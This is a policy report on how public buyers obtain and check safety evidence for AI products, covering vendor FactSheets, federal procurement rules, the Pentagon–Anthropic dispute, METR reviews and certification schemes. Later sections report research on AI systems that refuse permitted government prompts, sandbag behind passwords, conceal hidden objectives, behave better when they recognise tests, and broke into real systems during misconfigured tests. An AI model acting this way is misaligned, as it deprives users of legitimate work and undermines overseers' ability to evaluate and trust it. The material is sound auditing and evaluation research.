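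Their interviews offer some support for this approach. A privacy specialist at one agency described a vendor that answered imperfectly but honestly because it felt safe in the relationship and knew the request "wasn't a 'gotcha'". An agency can use even a poor answer to work out what to ask next. When a vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", the agency can ask who does the reviewing, how many outputs they check and how often they find a problem.

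TechBetter's *New research*, a summary by Ravit Dotan, a co-author of the study, goes further and advises agencies to judge a FactSheet by whether it is informative enough to start a conversation, and not to expect vendors to reveal everything at once. Vendors would then share more as the relationship developed.

An agency loses much of its leverage once it signs a contract, so if it waits for trust to develop, it may get the test results only after it has committed to the product. The study did not follow purchases from the first FactSheet to the final decision, so it can't show how often a vague answer led to a useful one. An agency could reduce the risk by having the conversation before it chooses a vendor and writing the answers into the contract. Audit rights like Everett's would let it keep asking afterwards.

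The Federation of American Scientists proposes that states require vendors to submit fact sheets to win and renew AI contracts. That would give vendors a stronger reason to submit them, but more than half of the FactSheets in the study had no performance results, so states would also have to define what counts as an acceptable answer.

Royall recommends cooperative purchasing, in which several governments buy through a contract that one of them has put out to bid. A vendor that met the contract's performance standard could sell to all of them. The coalition has taken a first step by collecting AI contracts that agencies can share. But Royall notes that suitable benchmarks for many public-sector tasks do not yet exist.

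### What this means for frontier developers

The study contains little direct information about companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The vendors whose staff Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed had at most 200 employees, and sold products such as software for evaluating proposals or analysing surveys. Many vendors build on a model that another company trained, and they told the researchers that they often could not describe its training data or internal workings because the developer had not told them. Some used the FactSheet to explain that they only integrated the model and that its performance depended on how customers used it.

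A binding contract doesn't solve this problem. Everett's agreement requires Govstream to explain how its AI produces outputs, including "training data sources". A vendor using a closed frontier model could not fully comply, because frontier developers disclose little about their training data. The city would have to accept a vague explanation, or the vendor would have to persuade the developer to reveal more, which a small software company has little chance of doing alone.

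A vendor could also complete the FactSheet without naming the model or its developer, because the "Model Information" field calls for a general description and gives "large language model" as an example. Some interviewees suggested adding a list of common models to choose from, since "everyone is using GPT". If the form also required the exact version and a link to its system card, an agency could find the developer's published safety evidence without the vendor having to obtain anything new. Vendors that switch between models would have to list all of them.

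It is unclear whether any frontier developer has completed a FactSheet itself. Kuehnert and colleagues do not name the vendors in their sample, and some of the forms are not public. When OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for government in January 2025, Emily Royall, then on the coalition's board, said she would encourage the company to fill one out, according to Government Technology's *New ChatGPT Gov Enables Use of Non-Publicly Available Data*. Her comment suggests that OpenAI had not yet done so. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have announced a FactSheet since then, or to have publicly accepted the vendor agreement.

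The GovAI Coalition has no rule requiring vendors to submit FactSheets. Its *Join the Coalition* page says that private-sector members are "encouraged" to submit them. Kuehnert and colleagues report that in practice a FactSheet has become an initial requirement for vendors that want to join the coalition or sell to its members. But a frontier developer can sell to a city without joining, and each city decides whether to insist on the form.

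Developers would also lose little by refusing. Polsky and Doty, one of whom worked for San José, argue that companies that rely heavily on state and local customers will feel pressure to meet their standards. That is plausible for a small company that sells only to cities, but much less so for a frontier developer. Everett's contract is worth $230,000 a year. If all 900 agencies spent that much with Anthropic, the total would be $207 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Large cities and states might spend far more, but the coalition also includes small towns and water districts.

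Developers are competing for these customers on price. OpenAI offers American governments ChatGPT with no licence fee, instead of the usual $15 per user per month, and takes 50% off eligible usage. A city with 2,000 users would save $360,000 a year in licence fees, which makes it harder to insist on a FactSheet before buying. The discount also leaves OpenAI with less revenue to lose if the city chooses another vendor.

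A frontier developer would find the form easier to complete than a small vendor would, because it already has test results and staff who can explain them. It could copy many of the answers from its system card, so its FactSheet might add little to what agencies can already read. The form asks about bias, errors and human oversight, which matter to a city that uses AI to deal with residents. It has no questions specifically about hijacked agents, help with weapons, or models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Its question about explaining predictions does not require interpretability evidence. To get evidence on these subjects, the coalition would have to write new questions and find people who could assess the answers.

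## How US federal contracts turn requests into conditions

Each city in the GovAI Coalition decides whether to insist on a FactSheet. Since December 2025, however, US federal agencies have had to ask vendors for a fixed set of documents when they buy a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued this rule six weeks before it withdrew its software attestation requirement.

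### Safety documents in a rule about politics

The rule is meant to secure political neutrality, not safety. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, which set two principles for LLMs that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" models answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. "Ideologically neutral" models don't favour partisan views unless the user asks for them. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the principles. This document, memorandum M-26-04, lists four things that agencies must request:

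| Item | What it usually contains |
|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | The uses a developer permits and forbids |
| Model, system or data card | A summary of training, known risks, safeguards and test scores |
| User resources | Tutorials or guides for programmers |
| Feedback channel | An inbox or contact for reporting biased or untruthful outputs |

A frontier developer can supply all this with little extra work. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, notes that many developers already publish at least some of it. The largest ones publish their use policies, system cards and guides online. The memorandum does close one gap, because it covers any LLM an agency buys, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. California's disclosure law applies only above a computing threshold, and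 many recent Claude models may fall below it.

Agencies may also ask for more if they need it to judge whether a model follows the two principles. They can request the methods and results of bias tests, scores for honesty and accuracy, and details of any training done abroad. But Vought told them to keep such requests directly relevant to the principles, so an official who wanted to know how often attackers hijack an agent would need another justification. A footnote lets agencies use the documents to compare bids on other grounds, provided the invitation to bid says so. An agency could therefore give a higher mark to the developer with the more informative system card.

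One optional item is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers on such instructions and found contradictory claims about what they can achieve. Explicit instructions reduced unsafe answers in some studies, while models in other studies remained unsafe despite them. Developers can also change a prompt at short notice. An agency can learn from the prompt how the developer wanted the model to behave, but it still has to test the model's actual behavior.

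In his memorandum, Vought advised agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. Without the weights, an agency depends on the developer for interpretability evidence, and the memorandum doesn't mention such evidence.

The rule exempts national security systems, models under free open-source licences, and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. It expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB extends it.

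### One clause on its way down the chain

Agencies had until March 2026 to change their procurement policies. In May, the Department of Energy issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an acquisition letter with the same title as Vought's memorandum. The letter contains a clause for the department's contracts that requires the contractor, among other things, to document each AI system's capabilities, limitations and known risks.

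Suppose a consulting firm wins a contract to review applications for energy grants. The firm uses a software company's document-analysis tool, which runs on a frontier model. The clause "flows down to all subcontractors at all tiers", so the firm has to put a version of it in its contract with the software company. The software company then has to learn about the model's risks from the developer or its system card.

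It is less clear whether the developer itself has to accept the clause. A company that sells the same service to everyone on standard terms may argue that it is a supplier, not a subcontractor. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that the government's demands will reach the developer anyway, because contractors will write them into their reseller agreements and terms for using a model. A developer could then face federal requirements without signing a federal contract. Vought, however, warned agencies that what they can learn through a reseller depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate.

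Compliance is a condition of payment. If the Energy Department finds a serious failure, it can give the contractor a deadline for correcting it at no extra cost. After that, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend parts of the AI system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or end the contract.

A contractor that lies faces a larger penalty under the False Claims Act. The Act applies to companies that knowingly submit a false claim for payment or cause someone else to submit one. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each claim, and a whistleblower can sue on its behalf for a share of the money. If the consulting firm's false statements about its AI tool cost the government $2 million, the firm could owe more than $6 million. A developer that knowingly supplied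 a misleading document for the firm to pass on might also be liable. Merchants that gave false answers on the card networks' questionnaire faced no comparable legal penalty.

The falsehood must also be material, meaning important to the government's decision to pay. The Energy Department's clause states that its requirements are material, but the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that such a label doesn't by itself make a requirement material. If the government keeps paying after it learns of a violation, that is strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. An agency that accepts a vague page about risks from every contractor would therefore weaken its own legal threat and encourage superficial compliance.

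The clause covers red-teaming more broadly than Vought's memorandum does. If the department asks, the contractor must describe the red-teaming done before release, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The memorandum mentions red-teaming only for bias, but the clause has no such limit, so an official could ask about hijacking. The contractor must also give advance notice of changes likely to affect the safety of the model's outputs, which would help with the problem of documents that describe an older version.

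The clause requires outcomes only for tests of bias, accuracy and neutrality, so a description of red-teaming need not include the results. The department might learn that a developer had attacked its own agent before release but not how often the attacks succeeded, unless the contractor counted the success rate among the "known limitations and failure modes" it must document.

For now, the clause also excludes the department's management and operating contracts, under which companies and universities run most of its national laboratories, including some of the places best equipped to test a frontier model. The department says it excluded these contracts because the rule is hard to apply to research, and it promises further guidance.

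### Three routes from preference to mandate

According to Tillipman, a federal preference can become a requirement in three ways. Congress can pass a law about what agencies may buy. The president can sign an order, which OMB and the agencies turn into procurement rules, as happened with M-26-04. Or individual agencies can write the preference into their own contracts without a government-wide rule.

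In the last route, which is the hardest to see from outside, an agency may begin by giving credit to bidders that have taken a voluntary step. Suppose it scores bids out of 100 and awards 10 points to developers that have put their models through government testing. A developer that declined could still win, but only with a bid at least 10 points better on everything else. Once most bidders take part, the agency can make testing a minimum condition without losing many of them.

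Tillipman's example of the legislative route is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors that wanted federal business had to document how well their products met the standard. Other public bodies and private companies then began asking for the same documents. Vendors also found it cheaper to build accessibility into one product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions, so private customers benefited even if they had never asked for it.

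This accessibility precedent is the most encouraging one for AI buyers, but it depended on two conditions that AI safety may not meet. First, many accessibility claims are easy to check, since a blind employee can quickly find out whether a form works with a screen reader. Second, the federal and commercial products were the same. Anthropic has sold the government a separate set of models, Claude Gov, with different safeguards and a different use policy. A bank might learn little about the version it buys from test results for those models.

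The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) followed the executive route. It began as OMB guidance on how agencies should approve cloud services and became a practical requirement for selling to them. Congress later put it into law. An agency can rely on an existing authorisation instead of repeating the whole security review. Like a shared questionnaire, this saves work, but the provider must also undergo an assessment. Tillipman uses FedRAMP to show how guidance can become binding. Her example of a federal standard spreading to private buyers is Section 508, not FedRAMP.

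She doesn't estimate what either programme cost. Under Section 508, companies had to design and test accessible products and document the results, but they could spread the expense over all their customers. A company that seeks FedRAMP authorisation for a service it sells mainly to agencies has fewer customers to share the cost. If authorisation cost $1 million and federal sales brought in $200,000 of profit a year, the company would need five years to recover it. Some smaller companies would not apply, and agencies would have fewer alternatives when a large supplier refused a request. Federal vetting can also be slow. Anthropic's clearance to support top-secret work took 18 months, although that process was separate from FedRAMP.

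Tillipman writes that federal risk frameworks outlast the administrations that create them. FedRAMP has lasted, but the software attestation did not. Industry can also slow a requirement down, as when defence contractors' objections narrowed a Pentagon cybersecurity standard and delayed it for years. M-26-04 has no law behind it and has an expiry date, so it may or may not last.

### Testing that only the government sees

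On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order on frontier models that explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. It invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft set the limit at 90 days. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in the first part of 2026, so a newer model could have replaced the one under review before the 90 days ended.

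The order applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates after consulting other officials. The decision depends on a classified test of what a model can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefence. A designation warns that a model is powerful enough to need special handling, not that it is safe. Outsiders can't see the threshold or how close a model came to it.

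OpenAI said within days that it would take part. Developers had reasons to accept. Tillipman notes that the government had not yet written the detailed terms, so companies that cooperated could help shape them. The leading developers were also already selling to the government and wanted to sell more. A developer that has gone through the process can mention it in a bid, and an agency that can't assess cyber risks itself will probably value that.

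Before the order, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had led this work through its testing agreements with developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing information on its assessments while the government implemented the order. Tillipman, who relays the report, adds that testing continued internally.

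The government can therefore obtain safety evidence that no private customer could demand, and it need not share that evidence with private customers. Under the order, officials share assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A hospital choosing between two models may be unable to find out whether the government tested either one, let alone what it found. The Pentagon examines the models it uses even more closely. According to court records, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it for military work, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests.

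Tillipman accepts that the test questions should stay secret, but would publish the general method and what a designation means. She would make CAISI responsible for the public standard, let accredited outside assessors do some of the testing, and keep the NSA's threat information in a confidential annex. Private buyers could then at least ask a developer for its result under a known method.

The detailed framework was due by August 1. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that it was still secret in September, when more than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the White House to publish it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large developers had seen the rules but most open-source developers had not. If agencies begin to favour models that have gone through the process, developers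 that know the rules will have a head start.

In a letter to Senate leaders that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked for more than publication. They argued that under voluntary transparency, companies decide how much to disclose, and they called for binding federal safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Congress could apply such requirements to every developer, while an agency's contracts can bind only companies that want its business.

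In October the White House and several leading developers released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes it as a path towards self-regulation and mostly welcomes it, but this commitment too is voluntary.

### When the buyer objects to the safeguards

A powerful buyer may also use its leverage to get safeguards removed. In 2026 the Pentagon used its leverage this way against Anthropic, which had supplied AI to US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024.

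The facts are unusually well documented because Anthropic sued. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

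On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designations followed in early March under two different laws.

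Much of the pressure came from the ban on other companies' dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, an average of $100 million a year, or about 2% of the company's 2025 revenue. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which is at least twenty times that yearly amount. The Pentagon could also turn to rivals. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

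#### What each side argued

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael described Claude as a "black box" that Anthropic could disable or alter during a war, and wrote that the company had sought a role in approving military operations. He later said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its two restrictions if officials called the company in real time. He also complained that Anthropic had become hostile in the press during the negotiations.

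Anthropic replied that its restrictions reflected what it knew about the model. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons on its own, and that existing law did not anticipate how much AI could reveal about Americans. Anthropic also said it could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it, or see how the Pentagon used Claude, so the restrictions were only promises in a contract. Its chief executive had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

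Lin found that the government had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence on access. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box AI model, so its only objection specific to Anthropic was a lack of trust. The government's behaviour didn't suggest much fear of sabotage either. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Agencies later worked with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity.

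The Pentagon's worry about reliability was better founded than its claims about a remote switch. A model can refuse a task because of its training, without anyone at the developer intervening. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. A refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That opacity would be a good reason to ask every developer for interpretability evidence, because the military would still have other black boxes after removing one developer.

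#### Two courts, two answers

Because the government had used two laws, Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts.

| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Does a "supply chain risk" require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
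| Did the government retaliate against Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin blocked the government's measures in March while the case continued. In August she ruled that they violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She also found that Hegseth had no legal authority to stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. By then, government lawyers had given up much of that ban. They told the court that contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and even as a general tool for writing military software, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary by the law firm Wiley.

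The appeals court in Washington was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, which it said posed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority upheld the designation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

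Much of the disagreement was over the word "manipulate". The law defines a supply-chain risk partly as the risk that someone will manipulate a system to deny or disrupt its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read the word as covering skilful control for any motive, so a restriction that Anthropic had openly negotiated could qualify. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling could turn ordinary licence terms into security risks. That warning seems fair, though the decision concerned one set of restrictions during a war and other courts may apply it narrowly.

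On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to the rehearing. Morse's reason was that the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

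Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon won't have to buy Claude. Lin's order leaves the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers and to end contracts lawfully, so it can keep insisting on "any lawful use". Trump also signed a national security memorandum in June that, according to Tillipman, directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. This includes contracts where those companies are only subcontractors. The Energy Department uses the same chain of contracts to obtain documents about a model's risks.

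## Whether buyers can use and check the evidence

The US government employs people who can examine a frontier model before its release, but most companies that buy one don't. If a hospital persuades a developer to hand over its safety evidence, someone at the hospital still has to work out whether the evidence is accurate and what to do about it. How hard that is depends on what the developer provides.

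### From documents to model internals

The times in this table are rough estimates.

| What the developer provides | Who can check it | Time needed | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, such as a system card | A procurement analyst, for gaps and contradictions | Hours | Legal trouble over a misleading statement |
| A test that others can repeat | An engineer who works with the model | Days | Embarrassing results, and rivals learning its methods |
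| Access for an outside tester | A few specialist organisations | Weeks | Leaks about an unreleased model |
| Access to the model's internals | A small number of researchers | Weeks or months | Theft of the model or its training methods |

An analyst reading a system card can notice that it describes last year's model or gives a success rate without the number of attempts, but usually can't judge the test itself.

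A repeatable test lets the buyer get its own result for the version it uses. Suppose a bank's engineer tries to hijack an agent 100 times and fails every time. The true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, because n independent failures rule out only rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. A run of 1,000 failures would lower the limit to about 0.3%. If the agent receives ten malicious emails a day, a 3% rate means a successful hijack every three or four days, and a 0.3% rate means about one a month.

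This calculation holds only if the engineer's attacks are as good as the ones criminals use. A developer can also train its next model on a published test. Specialist testers can write harder attacks and keep them secret, but they need time with the model and often help from the developer.

### What testers need from the developer

METR, the non-profit that surveyed developers' safety policies, also tests models before release. In June 2026, it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, mainly through the API that ordinary programmers use (METR, 2026). The model did so well that METR couldn't use the tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Without such a limit, it is harder to argue that a model is safe because it can't do something dangerous.

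For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mostly on information from Anthropic. The company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a staff member. METR also had ten business days to run a few of its own tests and could read the model's reasoning during them. Anthropic didn't pay for this work. Buyers who read METR's summary in the system card should know that Anthropic could review and edit it, though METR approved the final text.

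Questionnaires can work well in this setting. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it gave the company an "assurance checklist" of questions about whether the results could be misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence in the results. Unlike most procurement analysts, METR's staff knew what could go wrong with the tests and had their own results to compare with the answers.

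Confidential access of this kind is no longer unusual. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to internal models and non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A coalition that asked these companies to give an assessor this access would be asking them to repeat what each has already done once.

Preparing evidence for an outsider can also help a developer find its own mistakes. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment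 assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no others as serious. A customer that had asked in July for a list of incidents would have received an honest but incomplete answer.

### What confidential access changed

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, in which it argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of them and has generally agreed with their conclusions while finding the supporting evidence weak.

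The February 2026 report, for example, used a survey of Anthropic's staff to support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the report's conclusion because its own tests, and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a key field, supported it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence.

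In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considered a different danger, that of misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer didn't intend. Anthropic had argued that the risk of misalignment leading to catastrophic harm was low as of July. The METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

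For a buyer, why a model is safe matters as much as whether it is. Good safeguards may keep its successor safe too, but if the model is safe because it lacks some ability, the next release could have that ability and no longer be safe.

The reviewers saw Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the public version left out. Because of these examples, they thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer who read only the public version, however carefully, would have been too confident in the monitoring.

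METR had much fuller access for its next review and examined extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Readers can't fully check that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing, but it said much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.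 Another expert might therefore have reached a different view from the same evidence.

### Searching for a planted flaw

When interpretability researchers examine a model's internals, it's hard to know how much they miss, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's flaws. One solution is to plant a flaw and see whether other researchers find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether investigators could discover a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to exploit errors in the software that scores its answers during training. For instance, it would add chocolate to unsuitable recipes because it had learned that the software favoured chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study its internals and training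 data discovered the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with it, did not.

The experiment is good evidence for giving auditors more access, but weaker evidence for interpretability in particular, because the successful teams also had the training data.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, was less favourable to interpretability. The researchers trained four versions of an open-weight model from Meta for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and taught all 56 versions not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

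| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| The same, with a second AI model writing many varied prompts (best version) | 58.0% |
| The same, with the target model's internals adjusted to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Other tools that used the models' internals did better than the honesty adjustment, but none matched the best prompting tools. On one of the easier groups of models, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes neglected useful tools or couldn't tell useful output from noise, so a more skilled auditor might get better results with them.

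Buyers can also use these figures to interpret a clean audit. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden flaw, in the buyer's estimate, and the audit never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 4.5% if the auditor finds 58% of flaws, but only to about 6.7% if the auditor finds 35.5%. A developer that reports a clean audit should therefore report how often the same auditor, using the same tools, finds planted flaws. Buyers could ask for this number without understanding how the tools work.

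Auditors have had even more trouble with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an experiment in which one team built models that hid an ability until someone gave them a password. A second team had limited time to decide which models were hiding something. It judged one of five correctly, and two of five once it could train the models itself. If each verdict was yes or no, random guessing would have done about as well. Tools for examining the models' internals showed promise, but the team couldn't validate their results well enough to trust them.

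Real models are even harder to assess, because nobody knows the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes behaved worse when Anthropic's researchers suppressed its recognition of tests, which suggests that the ordinary tests made the model look better behaved than it was. The experiment doesn't show by how much, because the researchers may have found only some of the relevant patterns, and suppressing them may have disturbed something else. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

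### Whether to require interpretability

*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by one of its policy fellows, makes the case for using procurement to encourage interpretability research. It argues that federal agencies should prefer more interpretable models for high-stakes work, and suggests counting a model's opacity as a cost when comparing bids. Suppose one developer bids $10 million for a model that researchers understand poorly, and another bids $10.8 million for one they understand better. An agency that valued the better understanding at $1 million would choose the second. Developers would then have a commercial reason to fund interpretability research, which might in time make models harder to manipulate or easier to correct.

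But the agency would need a way to judge how much better researchers understand one model than another. According to the memo, ranking developers' interpretability work is "currently challenging" and standard measures may be premature. The memo also cites a 2025 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that reliably understanding models' internals could take five to ten years.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more broadly to talk of auditing AI developers, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. A minimum interpretability score would have the same problem. It could also direct money to the wrong methods, since the best tools in AuditBench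 didn't use the models' internals.

The memo also suggests that developers could disclose how they use interpretability to test their models. This disclosure requires no ranking, and buyers can revise their questions as the science improves. For now, a coalition would do better to demand the results of a search than to require a particular search method.

### What AI certificates cover

Most buyers will never read an audit of a model's internals, and many would rather have a certificate. An ISO 42001 certificate covers only how a company manages AI risks. AIUC-1, a newer standard from a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, includes tests of how an AI agent behaves.

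Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1, describes how a company gets certified. AIUC first helps the company fix gaps in its policies and technology. It then tests the working product for problems such as false answers, hijacking, data leaks and unsafe use of other software. Finally, a separate auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the product meets the standard. A buyer of a customer-service agent would learn much more from this certification than from ISO 42001, and Schellman presents the two as complementary.

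According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC-1 applies to specific deployments of an agent. If a software company gets a certificate for an agent built on Claude, its customers learn how that agent performed with its own instructions and safeguards, but little about Claude in another product. Schellman's list of tests, which isn't exhaustive, doesn't include tests for sandbagging or for whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

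AIUC wrote the standard, prepares companies for the audit, runs the technical tests and earns money from insurance for certified agents. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* quotes a consultant who warns that "the certifier and the insurer are the same entity", though Mindgard itself sells AI security services. The insurance interest could make AIUC stricter. Part of its income is contingent commission, which insurers usually pay only when claims stay low, so certifying a dangerous agent could cost it money. But AIUC also gains a customer whenever a company seeks the certificate, and companies may avoid a standard that is too hard to meet.

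### Who pays the assessor

Companies normally choose and pay their own auditors, which may be why the card-security scanners were so lenient. In 2026 the start-up Delve faced a more serious accusation.

Delve sold software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other security credentials. In *Delve*, an anonymous group calling itself DeepDelver accused the company of inventing evidence of tests and board meetings that never took place. The group also alleged that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions and sent them to firms that signed without checking. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group consisted of former customers, who used a leaked spreadsheet and claimed that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports they examined were nearly identical.

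Delve disputed the allegations and, according to Inc., attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Auditors do reuse wording, so templates could reasonably explain some of the repeated text, but they wouldn't explain evidence of a meeting that nobody held. Several Delve customers moved to its competitors. The press articles all rely on the same anonymous investigation, so they confirm the allegations less than their number suggests.

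Even if the worst claims are false, the case shows how little buyers check. A purchasing department typically files a SOC 2 report without checking it. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that legal liability may fall on the companies that relied on a flawed certificate. A buyer can protect itself by looking up the audit firm, confirming with the firm that it issued the report, and asking what its staff tested.

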